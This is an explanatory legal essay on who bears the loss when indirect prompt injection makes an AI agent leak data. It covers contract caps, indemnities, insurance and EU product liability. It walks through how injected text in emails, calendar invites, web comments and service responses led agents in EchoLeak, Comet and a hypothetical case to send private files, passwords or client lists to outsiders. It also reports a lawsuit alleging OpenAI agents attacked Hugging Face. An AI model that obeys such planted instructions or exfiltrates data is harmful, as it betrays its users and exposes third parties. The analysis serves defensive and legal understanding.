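# Legal liability when third-party content makes an AI agent leak data

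## How outside text makes an agent leak data, and who is involved

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks for a user, such as opening web pages, reading mail or sending messages. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can put instructions in it. The agent may follow those instructions as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it can cause a data leak. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a web page that contains such instructions, and the agent may also send private files or messages to a stranger.

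The cost of a leak may stay with the user or with the business that deployed the agent. It may instead pass to the AI vendor, which makes and supplies the underlying model; to the app maker, which built that model into a product and connected it to mail and files; to the person who wrote the outside text; or to the host, which operates the site where the text appeared. Lawyers can argue for each of these outcomes from contract, product liability, data protection, computer crime and platform immunity law, and the rules differ between the EU, the UK and the US. Most of the arguments depend on how the leak happens.

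### One stream for instructions and content

A language model takes in text as one sequence and produces a continuation. When an agent works on a web page, the sequence holds the app maker's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's text. The software around the model can mark where each part begins, but the model processes those marks as more text. Training makes the model give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in its construction stops a sentence on the page from working as a command. Older software can keep instructions and data apart. For example, a well-written database stores whatever a customer types in the "name" field as a name and never runs it as an instruction.

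Developers can reduce the risk that outside text will make an agent leak data, but they can't remove it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that some developers train agents to prioritize security. Some have also set which instructions take precedence when a system's standing instructions conflict with those from untrusted users and third parties. The security writer Schneier (2025) therefore slightly overstates the problem in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* when he writes that models have "no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data". Still, OpenAI said in December 2025 that such flaws in agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in agent) are "unlikely to ever" go away fully, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*.

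*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that suits lawyers better. Drawing on a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, it describes indirect prompt injection as outside content influencing an agent beyond the content's authority. It adds that permission to publish something does not carry authority to direct another person's agent. For example, if a site invites anyone to comment, a commenter who uses a comment to give orders to a visitor's agent exceeds that invitation.

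The same paper shows that injected text can manipulate an agent without making it leak data. Wang and colleagues let a seller plant text that steered a shopping-style assistant towards the seller's product. In one of three test environments, the text raised the share of simulated users who approved that product by an average of 77.4 percentage points. The seller never saw any of the users' private information.

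### Three conditions for a leak

For outside text to make an agent leak data, the agent must have access to private data, be exposed to outside content and have some way to send data out. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a phrase the Frontier Model Forum has adopted. The Forum's example is an email agent that can read messages from unknown senders, search the inbox and send mail. Removing any one of those abilities prevents this leak but makes the agent less useful.

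Someone controls each condition. The app maker decides what the agent can connect to and whether it may send anything without asking. The user grants the permissions and picks the task. The operator of a website decides whether strangers can post there. The conditions therefore give a rough idea of who might have stopped the leak. They also affect its size. The Forum points out that an injection that does little harm when an agent has narrow permissions can expose a great deal when the agent has free access to the user's files and stored passwords.

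Two cases from commercial products show the conditions at work.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025)

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that one email from outside a company could make Copilot leak the company's internal data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. The data at risk included everything Copilot could access, which Cybersecurity Dive listed as chat histories, stored documents, Teams conversations and other preloaded company data. The recipient did not need to open the email or click a link. An ordinary work question to Copilot was enough to trigger the leak, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

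Microsoft had protected Copilot with a filter for injected instructions, a mechanism that removed risky links and images, and a policy restricting where the program could send data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how all three failed. Copilot lacked a firm barrier between an outsider's email and the records of the company using it. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the basic design flaw was handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He compared the agent to a person who does everything he reads.

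Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. It tried a first fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. On 11 June it published an advisory that rated the flaw critical. By then it had made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a flaw, and that the repair took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them.

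EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration. Microsoft said that it had affected no customers, and Gruss agreed that there was no evidence anyone had been targeted, though he told Cybersecurity Dive that the default settings had until recently left most organisations exposed. In their paper's full title, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type. It was real-world in that Copilot was a product on sale, but nobody has identified a victim. The case still matters for liability because a customer could not have fixed the flaw during those five months and was unlikely to have known about it.

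### The calendar flaw in Perplexity's Comet (2026)

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. Researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a firm that sells security products for agents, found that a calendar invitation could make the agent read files on the user's computer and send them to an outside server. The user only had to ask the agent to deal with the invitation, and the agent still gave the answer the user expected. Zenity Labs (2026) also reported a second version of the attack, in which the agent could take passwords from the password manager 1Password or let the attacker take over the whole account.

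Zenity Labs' technical account, *PerplexedBrowser*, identifies the safeguards that Comet lacked. Comet did not sufficiently isolate the user's commands from untrusted input. It also did not restrict the agent's access to the user's local files, and the agent could read files and act without the user's explicit approval. Comet raised internal warnings during the attack, but only after the data had left the machine.

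Zenity told Perplexity about the problem on 22 October 2025, according to Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser*. Perplexity issued a first patch in January 2026, but the researchers bypassed it. A second patch, confirmed on 13 February, restricted the browser's access to local files and blocked the attack they had demonstrated. Zenity published its findings on 3 March. Some of the other protections were off unless the user turned them on.

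This too was a laboratory demonstration, with no reported loss. *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft*, an entry in the OECD's monitor, nevertheless classes it as an incident that led to direct harm. The OECD marks that text as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views. A claimant could not rely on that classification, since a court would ask whose data went where and what they lost as a result.

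The Comet case also contains an early dispute about responsibility. 1Password said the root cause lay in Perplexity's browser, not in its own product, and Zenity's announcement repeats this without objection. In the same announcement, Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, said the flaw was not a bug and called it "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". A defendant could use this statement to argue that everyone in the industry has the same problem. But Bargury also told The Register that Perplexity had put no restriction on the agent's access to the file system, as quoted by Jungco (2026) in *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. That helps a claimant, because limiting file access is an ordinary engineering choice, and Perplexity made it in February. The two statements are compatible, since the model's weakness may be unavoidable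 for now even though the unrestricted file access was avoidable.

### Text aimed at agents on live services

People are also planting such text outside laboratories. Google and the security firm Forcepoint reported in spring 2026 that attackers were using indirect prompt injection against AI systems in everyday use (Freestone, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*). In July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Reports like these make it hard for a vendor to call the danger unforeseeable, but a lawsuit also needs a particular victim with a provable loss, which they do not provide.

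The text that makes an agent leak data can come from a well-known company. At the start of December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's service was answering some of his routine queries with instructions for his AI agent to provide his login name, email address, network address, the location of his code and the agent's own operating instructions, none of which the queries required. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported the company's explanation that the responses were a security measure against suspected automated abuse. Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending such prompts. The developer handed over nothing, and there is no sign that any other agent did, though the company has not said whether it received any data. Had there been a leak, the victim would have faced a large company with a known address that had both written and hosted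 the text, but most victims will not have a defendant who is so easy to identify.

### Ana's client list

Suppose Ana runs a small firm and uses a mail app that runs on an AI vendor's model. The app can read her mailbox, open web pages and send messages. She asks it to summarise a supplier's page, where a stranger has posted a comment containing instructions for any agent that reads it. The app produces the summary, but it also sends Ana's client list, including real people's names and contact details, to an outside address without asking her first. Neither Ana nor the supplier had noticed anything odd about the comment. The firm loses 100,000 (in any currency).

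All three conditions were present: the client list was private data, the comment was outside content, and the app could send mail.

| Party | In Ana's case | What that party controlled |
|---|---|---|
| User and deploying organisation | Ana and her firm | The choice of app, the task and the permissions |
| AI vendor | The company that supplies the model | How readily the model follows instructions in outside text |
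| App maker | The company behind the mail app | What the agent can reach, and whether it asks before sending |
| Page author | The stranger who wrote the comment | The instructions themselves |
| Host | The supplier, which runs the page | Who can post there and what stays up |
| Affected persons | The people on the client list | Nothing |

The Frontier Model Forum similarly divides security work among model developers, deployers, tool providers, the hosts of outside services and users, and calls it a "shared responsibility". That describes good practice but doesn't settle who pays. It is also convenient for the Forum's members, because it makes customers partly responsible. The brief notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, and Ana can expect the other side to make that point.

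The 100,000 covers only what Ana's firm has lost or had to spend because the list got out. Her clients' losses are separate. The clients may get fraudulent calls, spend time changing their details, or worry about who now has their information. They never agreed to the app's terms and may not know that the app exists. Some may claim against Ana first, because they gave their details to her. She would then be defending those claims while making her own against the companies above her, over the same leak. Anything she had to pay the clients would be on top of the 100,000, and she might try to recover that from the companies too.

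### The legal terms

Negligence is carelessness that makes a person or company legally liable for the harm it causes. In English and American law, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company in its position, and so caused a type of harm that the law compensates. Ana would argue that a reasonable app maker does not let its product send a client list to an unknown address without asking for approval. The app maker would answer that constant requests for approval make such a product useless, or that its rivals' products don't ask for approval either.

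Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, however careful the maker was. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and the damage has to be a kind the product rules cover. That last requirement is a serious obstacle for leaked data in some places.

Causation has two parts. The first is whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This rules out almost nobody in Ana's case, because the leak depended on the stranger's comment, the supplier's open comment section, the model's weakness, the app's power to send mail and Ana's own request. The second is whether the connection is close enough for it to be fair to make the defendant pay. The vendor and the app maker have an obvious defence here, which is that a stranger's deliberate wrong came between their work and the loss.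 Courts often accept that such an act breaks the chain of causation, but they are much less willing to do so when the defendant's job was to guard against that very act. A locksmith who fits a useless lock, for example, cannot easily blame the burglar. Much of the argument over the AI vendor and the app maker is therefore about whether it was their job to guard against what the stranger did.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Ana's firm is the controller of its client list. The app maker is probably its processor, and the AI vendor is probably a further processor working for the app maker. The roles depend on what each company actually does, so an app maker that used Ana's mail for its own purposes would become a controller for that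 use. The US has no general federal law of this kind, though several states have adopted the same two terms.

More than one party may be liable. Under joint and several liability, Ana could collect the whole loss from any one of them, and would choose one with money. That party could then seek contribution from the others, which means recovering whatever it paid beyond its own share. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so if nobody can find the stranger, Ana bears the stranger's share of the loss.

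### No ruling yet

As of 5 December 2026, no court in the EU, the UK or the US is known to have decided who bears a loss from indirect prompt injection. The press could have missed a private settlement or an unreported judgment in a small case.

The closest decision involves a court filing. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (August 2026) reported that a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group had hidden instructions in a filing to make any AI system reading it side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and took away his right to file electronically. This is thought to be the first sanction of its kind in the US. The judge treated the person who hid the text as the wrongdoer, which may encourage people in Ana's position. But no data leaked, and the judge did not have to divide a loss among several companies.

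A pending case tests vendor liability more directly. A public interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI in a California state court over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. These are allegations so far, and the case does not involve third-party text redirecting an agent. A judgment could still bear on how much care an AI company owes to outsiders. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported on 30 September that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

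## The case for leaving the loss with the user or customer: contract terms

A contract settles who bears a loss unless another legal rule overrides it. Ana's case involves two contracts, one between her firm and the maker of the mail app and one between the app maker and the AI vendor. Ana has no contract with the vendor unless the vendor also sells the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT. The sellers write the terms, small customers can't negotiate them, and the published versions leave most of the loss from a leak with the buyer.

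### What users agree to

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect in the US on 8 October, make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning steps that the service takes on the user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data. Users also use third-party content and connected services at their own risk. Anthropic gives no warranty of security or privacy. It excludes damages of every kind as far as the law allows, and caps any remaining liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous six months, whichever is greater.

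OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a rule specifically for agents. Users decide what access and authority an agent gets, and they are responsible for its actions and for the content it shares on their behalf, which comes close to describing a leak. They must also supervise the agent as suits the task, including by reviewing its communications. OpenAI warns users in capital letters not to enable an outside app in ChatGPT unless they know and trust it. Enabling an app counts as an instruction to send it the relevant data, and OpenAI takes no responsibility for the data once another company's app has it. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, OpenAI adds that it does not promise that any content will be secure.

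Both companies have separate terms for Europe. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland date from 28 September 2025. OpenAI's undated *Europe Terms of Use* also cover the UK and have an addendum for business users. OpenAI's rules on agents apply in Europe too, because the European contract includes its service terms.

| Terms | Version | Most the vendor will pay | Must the user cover outsiders' claims against the vendor? |
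|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US consumers | 8 October 2025 | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Yes |
| Anthropic, EEA and Swiss consumers | 28 September 2025 | Six months' payments or €100, whichever is greater, with exceptions | No |
| OpenAI, users outside Europe | 1 January 2026 | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Businesses only |
| OpenAI, consumers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Undated | No fixed sum | No |
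| OpenAI, business users in the same countries | Undated | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Yes |

Perplexity's cap is similar to Anthropic's. It is $100 or six months' payments, according to ConductAtlas' *Perplexity AI Terms of Service*, a record kept by a service that monitors companies' terms. If Ana pays 20 a month for her app on similar terms, she could recover 120 of her 100,000 loss under a six-month cap and 240 under a twelve-month cap.

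The last column of the table concerns indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Anthropic's US consumers promise to cover the company's losses and legal fees from their use of the service or its Actions. Suppose an agent leaks a neighbour's medical letter that was in the user's mailbox, and the neighbour sues Anthropic. On a literal reading, the user owes Anthropic whatever the neighbour wins, in addition to bearing their own loss.

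Google and Microsoft take a similar approach to consumers. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms that six AI services, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, offered EU consumers on 6 November 2025. Two people coded each service's terms against the same questions and then resolved their differences. All six companies made users solely responsible for their inputs and the outputs. None promised any level of quality or told users how to meet that responsibility. The study covers inputs and outputs in general, not agents that send data, and it predates OpenAI's rules on agents.

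### What changed when agents arrived

The older terms suited chatbots, whose answers a person reads before anything happens. The list of forbidden uses in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) did not yet mention Actions. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, Anthropic let Claude connect to outside services in May 2025 and released Cowork, an agent with controlled access to files on the user's computer, in January 2026. Anthropic updated its privacy policy later, in July 2026, to add details about the data it shares when a user connects another service, according to its *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

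Anthropic's clause on Actions was unusual for a while. In May 2026, ConductAtlas' *Agentic AI Actions and User Responsibility* listed no equivalent among 325 other platforms, although such a comparison can miss clauses that have the same effect in different words. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI added its own clause on 30 September, and Perplexity has revised its business terms to cover agents. Perplexity also has separate terms for Comet.

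The date of a leak could therefore matter. Before 30 September, OpenAI relied on a more general rule that makes users responsible for "Content", meaning the input they provide and the output they receive. A message that an agent secretly sends to a stranger fits that definition badly, because the user never receives it, but it fits the new rule much better.

### The argument for holding users to the terms

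Ana chose the app, the task and the page, and she decided what the app could reach. Only she knew what her mailbox was worth, since the seller can't tell a mailbox full of newsletters from one with a client list that would cost 100,000 if leaked. She could have kept the list elsewhere or given the app an account without it. She also benefits from the app, which saves her hours of reading.

If the seller had to bear such losses, it would probably also charge everybody more, including people who give their agents nothing sensitive. Ana pays 20 a month, or 240 a year, so a single loss like hers would use up a year's payments from more than 400 customers. A customer with valuable data can insure it or keep it away from the agent. Anthropic states in its US terms that it would not offer the service without the limits on its liability.

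Vendors also warn users. *Using Cowork safely*, an Anthropic support page from February 2026, advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive files, such as financial documents. It also told them to limit Anthropic's browser extension to trusted sites and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. A user who read this and then connected a folder of client records would struggle to claim that they were unaware of the risk. English and American courts also generally hold adults to terms they accepted, even if they didn't read them.

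Vendors can also argue from agency law, where an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. An agent's acts bind the principal if the principal agreed to them (actual authority) or led an outsider to believe the agent was authorized (apparent authority). Software can't be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A vendor would say this strengthens its case, because people answer for the tools they use.

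A Canadian tribunal reasoned along these lines in 2024, after a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong advice about fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and made Air Canada pay. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it supports the view that a business is responsible to outsiders for the software it uses. In a dispute with Ana, it would help her clients more than it would help the app maker.

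### Hidden text, authority and approval

The argument from choice is weaker when the harmful text is hidden. Ana chose her supplier's page, but she did not choose the stranger's comment and would not have noticed anything wrong with it. Advice to stay on trusted sites doesn't help when strangers can write on them. In the EchoLeak case, the recipient did not choose any source, because the instructions came in an unsolicited email.

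It is also doubtful that Ana authorised the disclosure. She authorised the app to summarise a page and, in general, to send messages, but not to send her client list to someone she had never heard of. The stranger can't rely on apparent authority either, because he knew the instruction came from him. Similarly, under English law, a bank that pays a forged cheque generally can't charge the customer's account, because the customer never gave the order. But a customer who fills in a cheque so carelessly that someone can easily raise the amount has to bear the increase. The app maker would compare Ana's broad permissions to that carelessness, and in some cases the comparison would be reasonable.

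Agency law also deals mainly with whether outsiders can hold the principal to an act. Whether Ana or the app maker should pay is a separate question, and on that question the comparison with a human agent favours Ana. A human agent owes the principal a duty of care, and an assistant who sent the client list to a stranger because he followed an instruction in a web comment would breach it. App makers could take on some of that duty by contract. Loyal Agents, a research project that compared vendors' consumer terms in April 2026, notes that a company selling an agent can accept limited duties to its customers even when the AI vendor behind it does not.

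The terms are also ambiguous. Anthropic defines Actions as steps taken on the user's behalf and "based on your Inputs". Ana's lawyer would argue that a step based on a stranger's comment meets neither condition. Anthropic could reply that its terms allow for inputs to include third-party content, so the comment became part of Ana's inputs when the agent opened the page. But the terms also make third-party content the responsibility of whoever "provides it to our Services", which could mean the stranger who wrote the comment or the user who sent the agent to the page. Courts in the EU, the UK and California tend to interpret an unclear standard term against the company that drafted it.

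People use agents because they work quickly and out of sight, which also makes the duty to supervise hard to perform. Ana received a normal summary while the agent was leaking the list. Users can also do little to check an agent's defences in advance. Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six companies they studied forbid users to reverse-engineer the service or bypass its safeguards.

Approval prompts would give the user a real chance to stop a leak if they appeared at the right moment and showed what the agent was about to do. Perplexity made Comet ask before it logs in to a site or completes a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. Prompts at those two points would not stop an agent from reading a file and sending its contents to an outside server. People who approve dozens of harmless steps a day also stop reading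 the prompts. Ana's app did not ask her at all. If she had clicked "yes" under a message that named the client list and the unknown address, the case for leaving the loss with her would be strong. A click on a vague request to "continue" would prove much less.

### Whether courts would enforce the terms

Consumers in the EU have the best protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to ask whether a seller who dealt fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. A consumer might well agree to answer for the permissions she grants, but she would be less likely to accept nearly all of the loss caused by text she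 could not see, in a system that only the vendor can repair. Pandit and colleagues call the terms they studied potentially unfair because they give users responsibilities they can't fulfil. That is an academic judgment, and no court is known to have ruled on these clauses in a case involving an injected instruction.

The EU's Digital Content Directive also requires digital services to have the security that consumers can reasonably expect, even when the consumer provides personal data instead of paying money. The supplier can depart from this standard only if it tells the consumer which feature falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts that. A warning on a support page, or a general statement that AI makes mistakes, would probably not be enough. If the service breaches the standard, the consumer can have it repaired, get a price reduction or end the contract. The Directive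 leaves damages to national law, so a consumer with a large loss still needs a domestic rule to recover it.

The European terms already reflect these laws. Anthropic lifts its cap for consumers wherever a limit would be unlawful, including for breaches of their right to services that are of satisfactory quality and fit for purpose. A consumer could therefore argue that an agent that follows strangers' instructions is not fit for purpose, and that the €100 limit does not apply. OpenAI promises European consumers reasonable skill and care. It accepts responsibility for losses that were caused by its breach of the terms or were reasonably foreseeable when the contract began. OpenAI has said publicly that prompt injection is unlikely ever to go away, so it would struggle to call a leak unforeseeable. It would more likely rely on a clause in the same terms that excludes responsibility for events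 beyond its reasonable control.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies a fairness test much like the EU's. It also prevents a trader from excluding the duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, or from limiting liability for a breach to less than the price paid. For paid digital content, the trader can't restrict liability for unsatisfactory quality at all. An agent that runs on the vendor's servers has features of both a service and digital content. If a court treats it as a service, a cap at six or twelve months' payments might survive, provided it is fair and covers the full price. If the court treats it as digital content, the cap fails for claims of unsatisfactory quality.

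None of this consumer law helps Ana, who was acting for her business. OpenAI's European addendum for business users caps liability, includes an indemnity, and puts the contract under California law. Anthropic's European consumer terms prohibit business use and exclude liability for lost profit and lost business. A self-employed person who does client work on a consumer account could therefore lose consumer protection without gaining a negotiated contract.

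UK law gives businesses some protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a limit in one side's standard terms has to be reasonable. When the limit is a fixed sum, the court considers the seller's resources and whether it could have insured itself. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), the courts refused to enforce a £100,000 cap against a council that had lost money through faulty tax software. The supplier held £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits because two experienced businesses of similar strength had negotiated the contract. Ana's position is closer to the council's. But the Act usually applies only if UK law governs the contract, and AI companies often choose another law.

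EU law gives businesses less protection from unfair contract terms than it gives consumers. German courts review standard terms between businesses, but the law varies in other member states. The EU Data Act also makes some terms unenforceable when one business imposes them on another, including terms that limit liability for gross negligence. This rule covers terms on data access, data use and breaches of data-related obligations. It might apply to a leak by an agent, but this is untested.

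Many AI companies choose California law to govern their contracts, so it matters outside the state too. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another", or for a violation of law, whether willful or negligent. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also applies to clauses that only limit damages for willful injury. The court left parties free to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

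A California business can usually use a contract to protect itself from liability for ordinary negligence, unless its service affects the public interest. Courts have mostly applied that exception to services people can't do without, such as hospital care, and a mail assistant doesn't obviously qualify. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the same court refused to enforce an advance release from liability for gross negligence, which it described as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from the ordinary standard. A vendor that used several defences, all of which failed, would probably not meet that description. A company that knew of a working attack and left it open for months without restricting the agent might. Ana could also rely on the reference to a violation of law, since California requires businesses to take reasonable care of certain personal information.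 If the seller broke that rule, its cap might not protect it.

A cap may also be easier to challenge if it does not mention negligence, because English and California courts expect clear words before they let a company escape liability for its own negligence. Anthropic's US cap mentions negligence, but OpenAI's cap covers liability "under these Terms" and does not, so a claimant could argue that OpenAI's cap applies only to contract claims.

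US judges may decide few of these questions. OpenAI requires users outside Europe to bring most disputes individually before a private arbitrator unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, though they can still use small claims court. A person who lost a few hundred dollars has little reason to start arbitration alone, and an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent.

### People who never agreed

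A contract generally binds only the people who made it. Ana's clients never accepted the app maker's terms or the vendor's, so neither company can use its liability cap against them. The clients still need a legal claim outside contract, such as negligence or a breach of data protection law, and must prove a loss. EU product liability law also forbids a manufacturer to use a contract to avoid its liability to injured individuals.

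The contracts can still decide who pays in the end. Suppose the clients sue the AI vendor and win 30,000. If the vendor had sold the agent directly to Ana's firm with an indemnity like OpenAI's for business users, the vendor could ask her firm to cover the 30,000 and the vendor's legal costs. That would bring the firm's total loss to 130,000 plus those costs. An indemnity is harsher than a cap, which only limits what Ana can recover. A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity if the vendor's own carelessness caused the leak, especially if the wording does not clearly cover such carelessness.

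In the original example, Ana has no contract with the AI vendor. This can also help her, because the vendor's cap applies to claims by the app maker and not to hers. However, her contract with the app maker may contain a clause that protects the app maker's suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such clauses for their own suppliers, and both English and American law allow someone outside the contract to rely on one. If Ana's app maker included a similar clause, the vendor could claim the benefit of a cap in her contract.

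### Contracts between the AI vendor, the app maker and the business customer

The app maker buys access to the model on business terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (in effect since 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*) limit each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous twelve months and exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. Anthropic does not warrant that the service will be error-free, and it takes no responsibility for features or content that other companies supply through the service. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* likewise leaves customers to decide whether to use third-party services, and adds those services' terms to the contract.

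One injected instruction can affect many customers at once, so the total loss can be far larger than a cap set at one year's fees. Suppose the app maker pays the vendor 50,000 a year and the same comment makes its product leak data from 500 firms like Ana's. If each firm loses 100,000, the total is 50 million, and the vendor's cap would cover a thousandth of it.

For agents in early release, the limit can be lower still. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for a beta or preview service to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. The app maker in the example would get at most $1,000. OpenAI offers its beta services without any indemnity or any warranty that content will be secure. Vendors often release agents as betas or previews, and Anthropic called Cowork a research preview. Preview status gives customers a clear warning, but it also leaves them with the least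 protection when a product is new and its weaknesses are least understood.

Under the indemnities, Anthropic promises to defend business customers against claims that their use of the service infringes intellectual property, such as copyright, but not against claims over data leaks. The customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs or other data the customer provides, and the cap does not apply to this obligation. Suppose an app feeds a client list into the model, the list leaks, and the affected people sue Anthropic. Anthropic could argue that the claim relates to the app maker's inputs, so the app maker has to pay without limit. The app maker would answer that the claim is about the model's behaviour. It could also point to an exception for claims that arise from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law.

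The app maker's best contractual claim against the vendor may be for breach of confidentiality. Anthropic treats customer inputs and outputs as confidential and promises to protect them from unauthorised disclosure with at least reasonable care. In a typical leak, however, the model only returns a command to the app maker's software, which then sends the data. The vendor would argue that it disclosed the data only to its own customer. That defence is much weaker if the vendor runs the whole agent on its own servers. Either way, the cap of twelve months' fees applies to the claim.

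A data processing agreement might give the customer more. EU and UK law require this contract between a controller and a processor, in addition to the duties the law imposes on each of them. It normally covers security measures, the use of subcontractors and how quickly the processor must report a leak. Anthropic's agreement and OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) each form part of the vendor's main business contract. Breach of a specific security promise is easier to prove than breach of a general duty of care. But the vendor will argue that the main contract's cap covers the promise because the promise is part of that contract, and Anthropic's cap extends to any damages related to its terms.

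Large customers often negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches, and sometimes an indemnity for the cost of notifying people and responding to regulators. An app maker might accept liability of up to 5 million for a data breach to win a bank as a customer, while its own claim against the AI vendor is capped at 50,000. If the bank then loses 5 million because the model followed an injected instruction, the app maker bears 4.95 million. It can protect itself by limiting what the agent may do or by buying insurance, but it can't retrain the vendor's model. App makers that serve large businesses therefore have a stronger reason to restrict their agents than those that sell only to small customers like Ana.

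### Insurance for a leak

With caps this low, Ana's own insurance may be worth more to her than any claim against the app maker. The policy most likely to pay is cyber insurance, which typically covers the cost of investigating a leak and notifying people, as well as claims by those whose data leaked. It often does not cover the commercial value of the information, so if much of Ana's 100,000 loss is business that went to a competitor with her client list, she may have to bear that part herself.

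Cover under many cyber policies depends on unauthorised access to a computer system. Ana gave the app access to her mailbox and the stranger never logged in, so an insurer could deny that any unauthorised access took place. She would reply that the stranger used her system, through the agent, without permission. A policy that covers any unauthorised disclosure of personal data avoids the dispute. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition went further and offered an addition to its policies that expressly covers security failures caused by AI. Crime insurance is less useful here because it mainly covers stolen money and property. It would matter more if the injected text had made the agent send a payment.

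Other insurers have moved toward excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions change little for data leaks, since many general liability policies already excluded the disclosure of personal or confidential information. An exclusion in professional liability insurance would matter more, because an app maker would use that insurance to pay a claim like Ana's. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. An app maker with that exclusion might have to pay the claim from its own funds, and a small company might not have enough.

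The contract terms still matter if Ana is insured. An insurer that pays her normally takes over her right to claim against whoever caused the loss, but gets no better right than she had. If her contract caps the app maker's liability at 240, the insurer can recover no more than 240 from the app maker under that contract, and will probably take that limit into account when it sets her premium.

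## The case for making the AI vendor pay: EU product liability

EU law gives people injured by a defective product a strict liability claim that the seller's terms can't remove. The rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software for the first time. Each member state has to write the directive into its own national law.

Only natural persons can claim (Article 5), so Ana's firm has no claim under the Directive if it is a company. The people on her client list could have a claim, and so could Ana if she trades in her own name. They would need to prove damage of a kind the Directive covers, and privacy harm alone is not enough. On most of the earlier steps, however, the Directive gives them a much stronger position than Ana's contract gives her.

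### When the new rules apply

The new rules start on 9 December 2026, so a leak on 5 December still falls under older law. Article 2(1) originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. Products placed on the market before 9 December stay under the 1985 rules (Article 21).

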